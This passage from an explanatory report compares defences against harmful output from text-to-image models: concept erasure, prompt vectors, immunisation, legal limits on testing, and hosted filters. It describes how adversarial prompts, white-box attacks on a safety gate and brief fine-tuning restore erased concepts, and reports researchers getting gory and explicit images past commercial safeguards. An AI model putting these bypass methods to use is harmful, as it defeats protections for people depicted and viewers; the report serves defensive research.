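| SalUn | 24.75% | 80.93% | 97.06% | 17.85 | 23.68 |

Concept ablation and MACE did as well with 20 images as with 1,000. SalUn and Self-Discovery worked poorly with 20 images and much better with 1,000, but the extra data also made the models' ordinary pictures worse. For horror, SalUn's EP rose from 4% to 46%, while its FID worsened from 18.94 to 46.57.

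Chen and colleagues explain that Self-Discovery adds new layers, which need a lot of data to train, and that SalUn uses unsafe images to find the weights to change. Concept ablation and MACE probably need so little data because the model already links the concept's name to its appearance, so twenty pictures are enough to identify it.

So the objection holds only for some methods. But a method that stops improving at 20 images can still perform poorly because of limits in the method itself. Concept ablation removed less than half the nudity regardless of the amount of data, and MACE made horror slightly worse, with an EP of about −15% at both 20 and 1,000 images.

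The experiment also varied only the number of images, which were spread evenly across the same terms in every set, so the results don't show how much a developer would gain from covering more kinds of violence.

Testing a defence takes more data than training one. If a defended model still produces unsafe images 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer therefore needs roughly 300 attempts with no unsafe image to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be fairly confident that it is below 0.1%. Each theme needs its own test, and the result applies only to prompts like those tested.

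### Cheaper ways to build a training set

One way to avoid collecting harmful images is to use only text. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to rewrite each unsafe prompt as a safe one with much the same content. They keep a rewrite only if CLIP rates it as similar enough to the original and a safety checker approves the image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from it. This left 572 pairs about sexual, violent, political and disturbing content.

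The pairs train one learned vector for each of these four themes, and the software places all four in front of the user's encoded prompt. The model's weights stay fixed. The main part of the loss is

max(0, ‖ε̃ − ε_safe‖² − ‖ε̃ − ε_unsafe‖² + M)

where ε_unsafe and ε_safe are the model's noise predictions for the original prompt and its rewrite, ε̃ is the prediction for the unsafe prompt with its theme's vector in front, and M is a margin. Suppose that for one number ε_unsafe is 0.5, ε_safe is 0.1 and M is 0.05. If the vector has no effect yet, ε̃ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.16 − 0 + 0.05 = 0.21. If training moves ε̃ to 0.15, the sum is 0.0025 − 0.1225 + 0.05, which is negative, so the loss is 0 and this pair has nothing more to teach. A second term keeps predictions for the safe rewrites unchanged.

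On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the defence reduced the average share of unsafe images from 38.19% to 2.36%, while the CLIP score for harmless prompts fell only from 26.56 to 26.30. It also reduced the unsafe share from 14.5% to 2.0% on five I2P categories that were not in its training data, such as self-harm and hate.

Jing and colleagues report that preparing the data took 12 seconds, compared with 1,400 seconds for PromptGuard, a similar defence that generates unsafe images and edits them. But the 12 seconds can't include every step, because generating one picture for each of the 572 accepted rewrites would take about 332 seconds at their measured speed of 0.58 seconds per image. That makes the process about 4 times faster than PromptGuard, not 116 times as they claim, and either way it saves only minutes of computing. It is more valuable that nobody has to generate or look at a harmful picture.

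In exchange, PromptSafe depends heavily on wording. To preserve the output of harmless prompts, a small network called a gate estimates how harmful each prompt is and scales the vectors accordingly. A prompt's wording only weakly predicts what it produces, so any such gate gives little protection when a harmless-sounding prompt leads to a harmful image. The result on unseen categories suggests that the gate works better than a toxicity score would, but its harmless training examples were COCO captions, and it may partly have learned to recognise their style.

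The measurements are also weak because the same safety checker filtered the training pairs and scored the results. That checker comes from the same earlier research as MHSC, the detector that found only 16% of the horror images, so the low unsafe share for disturbing pictures may be partly due to the checker. Like steering code, the vectors and the gate are separate from the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out.

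Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, keep images in the training data but make sure that they are safe ones. They take unsafe prompts from Lexica, and a language model changes only the harmful phrases. The model they want to protect then draws several candidate pictures from each edited prompt. Three filters follow:

1. Automatic detectors such as NudeNet reject any picture that still shows something harmful.
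2. A vision-language model checks that the picture contains everything else the prompt asked for.
3. Human reviewers compare the picture with the original unsafe prompt and decide whether it is an ideal safe version.

Each finished example pairs an unsafe prompt with a safe picture, much as DUO pairs an unsafe picture with a safe one. Reviewers see only pictures that the detectors have passed, so they should rarely see explicit material. The examples train an add-on module called SafePatch, which corrects the noise predictions of the unchanged model.

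SafePatch cut the share of unsafe I2P images from 27% to 7% and left the FID and CLIP score almost unchanged. Unlike concept ablation and MACE, it benefited from more data. Meng and colleagues tried 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, and each increase improved the protection. The largest set also cut the training steps from 50,000 to 25,000. But a person has to approve every example, so 10,000 examples require at least 10,000 human reviews, plus one for every rejected picture.

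Meng and colleagues concede that the manual review is subjective, hard to scale and prone to selection bias, and that the automatic checks make mistakes with stylised or ambiguous pictures. Strict filtering also tends to favour harms that are easy to edit out. For example, adding clothes to a person leaves the rest of the scene intact, but the ideal safe version of a picture of a massacre is hard to define. The module adds computation to every image and, like PromptSafe's vectors, is separate from the model's weights.

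### Why attack prompts go out of date faster than images

An adversarial prompt works only by exploiting a weakness in a particular text encoder or denoiser, so it may become harmless text when a developer fixes the weakness or changes the model. A picture of a stabbing, by contrast, is violent whichever model generated it, so its label stays valid as long as people agree on what counts as violence.

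The earlier tests of DES suggest the same. Ready-made prompts from MMA-Diffusion worked about half as often against undefended FLUX.1 as against undefended Stable Diffusion 1.5, although FLUX.1 may just be less likely to generate nudity. With DES, ready-made prompts almost never worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but an attack that searched for new prompts worked far more often.

Jing and colleagues found a similar pattern. Two ready-made attacks, CogMorph and RT-Attack, produced unsafe images from PromptSafe 1.25% and 0.42% of the time. They also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked and had access to the model's internals. An attack on the learned vectors raised the share of unsafe images from 6.25% to 9.13%, and an attack on the encoded prompt that misled the gate raised it to 11.00%. These figures come from different test sets, and none of them measures ageing directly. That would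 require testing one list of prompts on a series of models released over several years.

Images also become outdated, but more slowly. Newer models generate images in different styles, so a detector trained on images from 2022 may miss harmful ones from a current model. Meng and colleagues avoid this mismatch by generating the training images with the model they are protecting.

Developers who fine-tune on known attack prompts have to keep collecting new ones. AdvUnlearn generates its own attacks instead. This takes hours of computing, but most developers can get computing time more easily than a steady supply of new prompts.

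### What the law forbids

More money doesn't help with collecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because possessing such images is a crime in most countries, generally even when the purpose is to train or test a safety system.

In the UK, the ban covers AI-generated images. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Parliament extended the law in 1994 to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The article describes the legal reasoning in the UK, the US and Europe as still developing, because older laws were written on the assumption that every photograph recorded the abuse of a real child. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, AI images often depict real children, including existing victims.

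Most defences that learn from pictures can't be used against CSAM, because a developer can't lawfully have a model generate it for MACE, SalUn or DUO to learn from. Word-based methods remain possible, since UCE never generates an image and ESD stops at a noisy latent. A developer can also erase nudity altogether, so that the model has less to combine with its pictures of children, but this removes adult nudity too.

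Checking whether these defences work is a harder problem, because measuring either erasure proportion or attack success rate requires generating the images. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were either legally blocked from testing whether their models could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. As a result, "Developers cannot identify when safeguards fail".

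The memorandum proposed a defence for authorised testers. A government minister may make regulations that let approved people legally test whether a technology can create illegal material. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission, and the regulations may make it a crime to break the conditions. The government wanted to set the details in regulations because the technology changes quickly and new testers may need approval at short notice.

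The Act has since received Royal Assent, on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, and the factsheet from May confirms that it includes the testing defence. But nobody is protected until ministers make the regulations, which Parliament must approve, and authorise particular testers. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, according to *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF.

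The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In late August 2026, the official text still marked this offence as not yet in force. According to the government's factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. It could still affect safety research, because one important test of unlearning is whether someone can fine-tune the concept back into the weights, and for CSAM that would mean building such a tool. The Act has a defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, but they have to prove it after being charged, so it is a poor basis for routine testing.

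Collections of adult images also carry legal risks. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), another law firm's guide, lists new offences that apply from 6 November 2026. They cover possession of pornographic images that show strangulation, suffocation, sex between relatives or sex with someone under 16, even if the people are only acting. They also cover AI images that a reasonable person would take to show real people, and files acquired before they took effect. A researcher with thousands of generated sexual images could easily hold some illegal ones without knowing it. Having a legitimate reason is a defence, but the researcher would have to prove it.

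Software can help identify known CSAM without anyone looking at the pictures. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a database of fingerprints of illegal images. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* describes plans by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, to require more services to use it. Developers could also use it to remove known CSAM from their training data. They can't use it to test whether a model can generate new abuse images, because a new image has no fingerprint in the database.

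## Who decides what counts as harmful, and where does a concept end?

Someone has to decide what counts as unsafe before collecting unsafe examples. In plain unlearning, the developer specifies what to remove, with a word in ESD and a set of pictures in SalUn, and anything left out stays in the model. Compiling a fixed list for fine-tuning involves the same decision. SafeText, for example, uses a cut-off on a prompt-sharing site's ratings.

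Adversarial training still requires someone to name the harm. The attacker finds the model's weaknesses without help, but it needs a goal. In AdvUnlearn, the attacker succeeds when the defended model responds to its prompt as the original model responded to the target concept. If that concept is "nudity", a prompt that produces an image of a beheading doesn't count as a success, so the defender never trains against such prompts, however long the search runs.

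### People and detectors disagree

For their benchmark, Chen and colleagues use the same broad definition as Safe Latent Diffusion, which covers anything that might cause anxiety. They credit it to *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal for documenting datasets. The definition works for warnings, because a curator who is unsure can mention the problem anyway. It is too broad for deciding what a developer should delete, since even a picture of a spider makes some people anxious. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a narrower description of each of their three themes, and relabelled I2P because its existing labels were too inconsistent.

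Detectors differ much more than a single accuracy figure suggests. The benchmark reports recall, the share of the experts' positive images that a detector finds, and F1, a score that also penalises false alarms. Together they show how many images a detector flags compared with the experts:

images flagged / images labelled by experts = 2 × recall / F1 − 1

For every 100 images that the experts called horror, the question-answering model flags about 126, CLIP about 83 and the classifier MHSC about 22. These figures come from each detector's recall and F1, because the ratio of flagged images to expert-labelled ones is 2 × recall / F1 − 1. For the question-answering model, this is 2 × 0.9475 / 0.8375 − 1 ≈ 1.26. A developer who switched from MHSC to the question-answering model would therefore flag more than five times as many images as horror in the same set.

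Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreements to different levels of tolerance, to abstract or artistic content and to differences in image quality. They recommend detectors with adjustable boundaries.

The choice of detector can also change how effective a defence appears. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) tested several methods on FLUX.1-dev after adding a module that makes the model produce explicit images. The paper scored the I2P results with NudeNet and with Qwen-VL, a vision-language model that judges the whole picture.

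| Defence | Unsafe according to NudeNet | Unsafe according to Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 8.1% |
| ESD | 59.4% | 9.8% |
| EraseAnything | 54.9% | 8.9% |
| MCE | 47.2% | 9.0% |
| Azam and colleagues' method | 39.6% | 1.7% |

MCE, an erasure method, appears to reduce unsafe images when NudeNet counts them but to increase them slightly when Qwen-VL does. Azam and colleagues' method, which adjusts the model's attention during image generation, cuts the unsafe share by 30% on one measure and 79% on the other. The two detectors' results for the undefended model were closer on SneakyPrompt's adversarial prompts, at 81.5% and 60.0%. They may agree more on plainly explicit images than on borderline ones.

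### Why horror is the hardest theme

Most methods that change the weights did worst on horror. The table gives the erasure proportion (EP) on I2P prompts for models that Chen and colleagues trained on one theme at a time. SalUn and concept ablation used 200 images per theme.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 72.11% | 94.24% | 44.65% |
| SalUn | 80.93% | 76.08% | 35.87% |
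| Concept ablation | 46.75% | 78.96% | 27.21% |
| UCE | 64.60% | 65.42% | 5.07% |
| ESD-u | 64.00% | 17.87% | 2.04% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 96.96% | 99.42% | 90.04% |

Chen and colleagues argue that nudity and violence usually involve something concrete, such as a body part or blood, while horror often comes from mood, atmosphere and symbols. An empty corridor can be frightening without containing any object that a developer could list. On the 4chan prompts, AdvUnlearn removed only 13.56% of the horror.

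That can't be the whole explanation, because Safe Latent Diffusion removed 90% of the horror using the same five terms. The model evidently associates those words with much of what people find frightening. But Safe Latent Diffusion computes a new direction for each image as it is generated, whereas a weight edit is fixed beforehand, often with settings that its developers tuned on nudity. The detector also overstates the problem a little because it flags more horror than people do, so some of what AdvUnlearn missed may be images that the experts would not have flagged.

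### Erasing a broad word

A developer who names a broad concept to erase presumably wants everything under it removed. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark called Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) to test whether this happens. SEE groups 79 everyday objects into 11 classes, such as vehicles, animals and food. Each object has 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", that combine three sizes, three colours and three materials. There are 5,056 prompts in total, with four images for each.

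They erased a whole class by name from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted the model for members of that class. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP still recognised the erased class.

| Erased class | Original model | UCE | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.65 | 94.19 | 91.55 | 93.20 |
| Animal | 92.56 | 94.81 | 89.68 | 93.10 |
| Food | 94.31 | 89.83 | 88.01 | 89.70 |
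| Kitchen | 94.52 | 63.12 | 58.87 | 64.90 |
| Indoor | 85.99 | 61.56 | 57.38 | 60.70 |

After AdvUnlearn erased "animal", the model drew animals as reliably as before. Across all six methods tested, the model still drew members of the erased class more than 80% of the time in seven of the 11 classes. The paper's text gives six in one place and eight in another, but its table supports seven. This is probably because people who post a picture of a car online call it a car, not a vehicle, so the model learned to draw cars with little reliance on the word "vehicle".

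"Violence" is a broad word too, and captions of stabbings may seldom use it. Saha and colleagues tested only objects, so their figures don't show how much unsafe content escapes in the same way. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues suggests the amount depends on the theme, because "nudity" covered its related words much better than "horror" did.

The same methods also removed things they should have kept. In a second test, Saha and colleagues erased specific concepts and checked two groups of prompts, one with the erased concept and its variants and the other with everything else.

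| Method | Erased concept and variants still drawn | Other concepts still drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.70% | 92.17% |
| UCE | 30.00% | 66.85% |
| RECE | 23.08% | 57.62% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.70% | 54.90% |
| ESD | 32.80% | 53.90% |
| SPM | 34.44% | 53.30% |

The edits missed some variants of the target concept and also damaged related concepts. A model edited to remove "bird" still drew a red bird, and one edited to remove "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. The sizes of these effects need some caution, because SPM damaged other concepts most here, but in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues its images followed harmless prompts better than those of any other method.

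Erasing an object can also shift its attributes onto other objects in the image. Saha and colleagues prompted for two objects and gave only the first an attribute, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". In the original model, the attribute spread to the second object 35% of the time. After the first object was erased, the rate was 52% for UCE and 60% for AdvUnlearn, with results such as wooden birds. If violent images behave the same way, a model that no longer draws knives might respond to a prompt for a bloody knife on a tablecloth by putting the blood on the tablecloth, though nobody has tested this.

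A developer can list a concept's variants instead of relying on the broad word. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" together, the models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better.

### Several prompts instead of one keyword

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, treat the keyword itself as the fault. A word marks one point in the model's representation of a concept, and people can reach the rest of it by other descriptions. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, replaces the keyword with a set of prompts that put the target in different contexts, and pairs each with an anchor in the same context. To erase the actor Henry Cavill, "Henry Cavill waving" might be paired with "a man waving". Training then minimises the average, over contexts k, of

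‖ε_new(k + target) − ε_old(k + anchor)‖²

plus any term for preserving other concepts that the underlying method already has. Because both prompts contain "waving", the trainer has no reason to remove waving.

For nudity, Pham and colleagues added about 20 such prompts to existing methods and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts. The original model produced 743, of which 320 were buttocks, female breasts or genitals. Each cell in the table gives the count for one keyword, then the count for several prompts.

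| Method | All exposed parts | Buttocks, female breasts and genitals |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 377 → 212 | 163 → 88 |
| AP | 355 → 172 | 165 → 72 |
| AGE | 300 → 244 | 131 → 109 |
| UCE | 253 → 196 | 90 → 78 |
| ACE | 39 → 49 | 24 → 27 |

ESD and AP improved greatly, and their FIDs improved too. UCE's gain came mostly from fewer armpits, bellies and feet, and its CLIP score fell from 31.27 to 29.30. ACE was already close to complete erasure and became slightly worse. The approach therefore helps weak methods more than strong ones. It gives limited protection against attack, since Ring-A-Bell succeeded against the diversified version of AP about 40% of the time, down from around 50%.

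Adding context to a prompt helps only up to a point. In tests on Henry Cavill, prompts with a moderately detailed scene worked best. Crowded scenes, with a bridge, a dawn sky and another man in a campaign T-shirt, worked less well because the other details made the actor less prominent.

ChatGPT writes the contexts, and a recognition model then discards any prompt that doesn't reliably produce the target. This saves labour but limits the method to the forms of nudity that one model lists and the other recognises. Other defences also delegate such decisions. A language model chose which harmless prompts AdvUnlearn should protect, and GPT-4 suggested the keywords that S-GRACE preserves. Much of the practical definition of harm in this research therefore comes from general-purpose AI models, and few people review it.

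### What disappears with the target

Some harmless concepts nearly always appear with a harmful one. A nude picture contains a person, so training a model against nudity can also train it against depicting people. Pham and colleagues describe the same entanglement between "man" and "woman", whose representations share faces and bodies, so erasing one damages the other.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*. For each erased target, they chose one harmless companion concept and prompted the model to draw it. They then used CLIP to pick the best label for each picture from that concept and 80 everyday objects. The score is the share of pictures that CLIP labelled correctly.

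| Model | "Person", after erasing nudity | "Stars", after erasing Van Gogh | "Freshwater", after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE (their method) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

After AdvUnlearn erases nudity, the model struggles to draw a person, but its FID doesn't reveal this, rising only from 14.12 to 15.53. Both methods that train against attacks did much worse on "person" than plain ESD. A plausible reason is that each attack contains some of the harmless content as well as the harmful content, and training pushes the model away from both. If so, adversarial training makes a poorly defined target more damaging, because it enforces the same mistake over a wider range of inputs. The attacks may not be the only cause, since AdvUnlearn also changes the text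 encoder, while ESD changes the denoiser.

The exact scores are less reliable than they look. When the team replaced CLIP with a similar network, SigLIP, AdvUnlearn scored 0.80, the highest in the table and well above the original model's 0.47, yet the paper's text describes AdvUnlearn as the weakest under both networks. The mismatch may be a misprint. The human check is better evidence. People counted how many pictures showed the companion concept, and their counts agreed closely with the CLIP scores (a correlation of 0.905). The main exception was STEREO, which drew people, though they were barely recognisable.

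ReCARE builds its list of things to protect from pictures of the target:

1. CLIP finds the words that best match the pictures, such as "naked", "person" and "scarlett".
2. For each word, the software measures how much of its embedding is perpendicular to the target's embedding. A small value means that the word is nearly a synonym, and a large one means that it is probably irrelevant.
3. It groups the words and drops the groups with the smallest and largest average values.
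4. It removes any remaining words that still lean towards the target.

Suppose the target points along (1, 0). A word at (0.95, 0.31) has a perpendicular component of 0.31, so the filter probably removes it from the protected list. A word at (0.6, 0.8) has a perpendicular component of 0.8 and may stay on the list. Without any filtering, the score for "person" fell from 0.94 to 0.88, and the learned-embedding attack CCE succeeded 27% of the time instead of 11%, because the protected list included harmful words.

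A person might also dispute some of the filter's results. In the paper's nudity example, the last step removes "body" along with "stripped". That is reasonable if the only aim is to stop nude pictures, but an anatomy teacher would want "body" on the list of words to protect.

### Harm that doesn't show in the picture

An image can be harmful for reasons that are not visible in it. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew wide criticism because people were using it to undress others in photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found that 53% of the images of people that Grok generated showed them in minimal attire. Much of that clothing would be unremarkable on a beach, but the pictures were wrong because of who they showed and because those people had not consented.

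A developer who wanted to prevent this by unlearning would have to choose something to erase:

- Erasing nudity would miss most of it, because someone in a bikini isn't nude.
- Erasing swimwear and underwear would catch more, but would also stop swimmers and clothes shops from making ordinary pictures. It would leave other humiliating edits untouched.
- Erasing the victims would require names or photographs of everyone who might become one. Even ten people are hard to remove cleanly. When Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities with UCE, a score for how well 15 others still resembled themselves was 31 out of 100, and diversified prompts lowered it to 24. If a user uploads the victim's photograph, the face isn't in the weights to begin with.

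Neither unlearning nor adversarial training can target consent itself. The same picture can be acceptable if the person shown asked for it and abusive if a stranger did, and changing the model's weights can't separate the two cases. In adversarial training, the attacker would need to score images for lack of consent, which isn't visible in the picture. The 53% figure has the same limit because it measures clothing. It includes people who wanted such a picture of themselves and leaves out abusive pictures of people who are fully dressed.

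An image editor receives the original photograph, so a developer could train it never to return a picture of someone wearing less than they wore in the original. That change is visible in the images, and it is much closer than nudity to the actual harm of undressing someone without their consent. However, the rule would also block people who want to try swimwear on a picture of themselves, and it would do nothing about images generated from a written description. None of the defences compared in the earlier sections trains on the difference in clothing between the original and the edited image.

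### Narrow or broad?

Suppose a developer can choose between a narrow scope, which removes sexual organs and extreme gore, and a broad scope, which removes everything on the benchmark's list of 14 terms, including "seductive", "weapons", "blood", "corpse" and "exposed bone".

Both the narrow and the broad scope remove useful medical images. A leaflet on checking for breast cancer needs images that the narrow scope removes, and the broad scope also removes images of surgery, wounds and fractures. A weight edit removes a visual feature regardless of what the image is for, so the developer can't exempt medicine by rewording the target. The loss is greater when an edit removes more than its target, as with SalUn, which removed a larger share of harmless body parts than of explicit ones.

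The narrow scope rules out the classical nude but leaves artists most other work. The broad scope would also rule out film posters, crime comics and anything like Goya's war scenes. Detectors already classify art differently from people, so a developer who tests with a detector will have trouble seeing how much art the model can no longer produce.

News images show the limits of both scopes. An article on arms control may need a drawing of a missile, which the broad scope forbids. The narrow scope would allow a convincing photograph of a bombed street that never existed, if it showed no gore. That picture is harmful because it is false, and falsehood, like consent, isn't visible in the image. Neither scope would stop an invented picture of two politicians shaking hands.

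Defining a harmful concept too narrowly harms the people in the pictures and those who come across them, while defining it too broadly harms patients, teachers and artists with a legitimate use. These users have no way to appeal, because the edit applies to everyone who uses those weights. Developers probably hear much more about definitions that are too narrow, because shocking pictures spread and people complain, while a nurse who gets a useless diagram just finds another tool. A developer who relies on complaints is therefore likely to drift towards a broad definition.

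A control that works during generation can be set differently for a hospital and a children's website. Azam and colleagues' method has light, moderate and strong levels. On I2P, Qwen-VL classified 7.0%, 4.0% and 1.7% of images as unsafe at these levels, compared with 8.1% with no defence. They call the method "a policy enforcement mechanism rather than a safety definition", and say that anyone deploying it would need to define the policy openly. The same should apply to models with edited weights. A developer could publish the erased terms, the detector and its threshold with almost no effort, and a hospital could then see that "exposed bone" was on the list before relying on the model.

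## Do these defences suit open models, hosted services and newer architectures?

A company that hosts a model can keep its checks in place, but anyone who downloads a model can remove them, which leaves only the changes to the weights as a defence. People who have the weights can also train them further, as hobbyists often do to teach image models a new face or style.

### Open models: training the concept back in

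Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, measured how well erasure survives such training. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained each edited model a little further. For this they used a method they call ESD-Attack, which reverses ESD's objective to train the model towards the erased concept, and the standard technique DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten kinds.

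| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

ESD-Attack completely undid ESD's erasure. On one consumer graphics card, it restored an erased object in about six minutes, and DreamBooth did so in about four. But recovery was uneven. In the model edited with UCE, ESD-Attack brought French horns back to 99.25% but tench to only 4.50%.

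For painters' styles, Liu and Zhang measured how closely the images matched a description of the style. ESD lowered the average score from 0.219 to 0.093, and ESD-Attack raised it to 0.217. DreamBooth raised it to 0.666, three times the original model's score, more likely because the model was reproducing its training pictures than because it had become better at imitating Rembrandt.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts were suppressed rather than removed. The DreamBooth results are weak evidence for this, because DreamBooth can also teach a model new subjects. Showing that the erased model relearned a concept would require comparing it with a model that never knew the concept. ESD-Attack uses words instead of pictures, so it is better evidence, but only if its training target comes from the erased model. The paper's description suggests that it does, but the notation in its formula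 seems to refer to the original model. If the formula is right, the training copied the concept back from a model that still had it.

Either way, someone with a few pictures and a few minutes can get the concept back. Neither test covered nudity or violence.

### GIFT: making the training fail

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, try to prepare a model so that further training on harmful pictures doesn't work. They call this immunisation, and IMMA is an earlier method of the same kind. The developer needs pictures of the harmful concept and pictures of safe things. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

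1. On safe pictures, the trainer uses the ordinary diffusion objective and adjusts the whole denoiser, to preserve its abilities.
2. On harmful pictures, the trainer adjusts only the cross-attention layers, using an immunisation loss.

The immunisation loss is

−‖ε_θ(x_m, c_m, t) − ε‖² + β · Σ_j (average squared difference between z_j and random noise)

where x_m is a noisy harmful picture, c_m is its caption, z_j is the set of internal values that the picture produces in layer j, and β is a weight. The first term rewards the model for denoising harmful pictures badly. That isn't enough, because a network can give bad output while its inner layers still hold all the information needed for good output, and further training could soon make use of it. The second term therefore pushes the inner values themselves towards noise. The noise has the same mean and variance as the original values, which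 stops the weights from drifting too far.

Alternating the safe and immunisation updates gives a slightly different result from adding them together. Suppose the model has one weight, w = 2, the safe loss is (w − 1)², the immunisation loss is w², and both learning rates are 0.1. The safe update has a gradient of 2 and moves w to 1.8. The immunisation update then has a gradient of 3.6 and moves w to 1.44. Computing both gradients at w = 2 and adding the updates would move w to 1.40. Alternating leaves w 0.04 further from 0, where the immunisation loss is lowest, but in this example also 0.04 further from 1, the best value for safe pictures. Abdalla and colleagues call this correction crucial for preserving safe concepts. It is proportional to the product of the two learning rates, so it is tiny at each step, and the derivation alone doesn't establish how much it contributes.

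GIFT was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornographic images, using different pictures for the immunisation and the attack. After ESD had erased Van Gogh's style, the model relearned it within 100 steps of further training. The model immunised with GIFT didn't produce the style until about step 600. After that, its images resembled the attacker's training pictures, but it still couldn't paint a cat in Van Gogh's style. The model immunised with IMMA produced only noise throughout, but it also became much worse at harmless subjects.

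The results for pornography were similar. ESD let it return quickly, and IMMA blocked it but damaged the model's ability to learn safe subjects. With GIFT, the model mostly produced noise or failed images but could still learn safe subjects. GIFT also resisted further training with LoRA, although it isn't designed around any particular training method. IMMA needs a separate immunisation for each method.

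A delay from step 100 to step 600 gives little protection by itself against a determined person. DreamBooth took about half a second per step in Liu and Zhang's test, so 600 steps would take roughly five minutes. The lasting difficulty in applying the style to new subjects gives more protection, if it holds up against attackers who use more pictures or a different training method.

Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT doesn't guarantee immunity, that they tested immunising against only one concept at a time, and that the method needs a representative set of unsafe pictures, which may be hard to collect. GIFT also can't change copies that people already have. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are public in their original form, so anyone who wants an unedited model can use one of those instead of attacking an immunised version. Immunisation would matter most for a model whose developer never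 releases the original.

Even if a skilled person can undo an edit to a model in minutes, the edit still helps people who don't try to undo it. Most people who download a model probably want ordinary pictures, and the edit works for them by default, with no separate checker to install.

### Hosted services: checks that users can't remove

A company that runs its own model sees every prompt and every finished picture, and can block either. It can also change a filter within hours, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. On an image-editing service, a checker can compare the user's photograph with the result, so the company could enforce a rule against removing clothes, the kind needed in the Grok episode.

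According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI's safety documentation describes text classifiers that block harmful requests before generation and a reasoning model that checks each picture before the user sees it. In June 2026 OpenAI told the BBC that it also uses human review and screens uploaded images, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). These descriptions cover the checks around the model and leave open whether OpenAI also edits the weights. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies synthetic media, told 404 Media that the prompt guardrails on OpenAI's DALL-E were "pretty good" and that OpenAI also filtered its images.

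Mindgard, a British security firm, found that a harmless-looking prompt with no subject specified led ChatGPT to make gory and sexualised pictures. The BBC contacted OpenAI about the finding, and OpenAI added safeguards, but the researchers found that small changes still got past them. A prompt like this gives a prompt check little to detect, so blocking the images depends almost entirely on the picture check. According to *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, an October 2026 article from the Swiss news site Watson, security researchers also got explicit images from OpenAI's and Google's image models in about 13% of attempts.

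In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested commercial prompt checks and found that between 2.06% and 99.16% of attacks succeeded, depending on the check and the attack. Their own check reads the embedding of the marker that the text encoder places at the end of each prompt. This marker collects information from all the words, and its embedding differed clearly between harmless and adversarial prompts. A small neural network uses this embedding to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is unsafe, the software searches for a rewording that the network classifies as safe and that keeps as much of the meaning as possible.

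At most 5.48% of attacks that swap explicit words for innocent ones succeeded, as did at most 1.12% of those that add strange symbols. The second step is less thorough, and SafeGuider removed between 82% and 89% of explicit content on kinds of attack that weren't in its training data. These are the developers' own figures, and an attacker who optimised prompts against the network might succeed more often.

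Qi and colleagues argue that service providers also need to give people who word a request carelessly a safe picture instead of a refusal or a black square, and to keep giving good pictures for harmless prompts. Editing the weights can make those pictures worse for every customer, but it meets the first need well because the edited model always produces an image.

Unlearning helps more by leaving fewer unsafe pictures for the checks to catch. Suppose the original model draws 40 unsafe pictures for every 100 risky prompts and the picture check misses 5% of them, so two get through. If unlearning removes 70% of the unsafe pictures, the model draws 12 and an average of 0.6 get through. This assumes that the two defences fail independently, which is optimistic because the pictures that survive unlearning may often be borderline ones that the check is also more likely to miss.

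### When two defences get in each other's way

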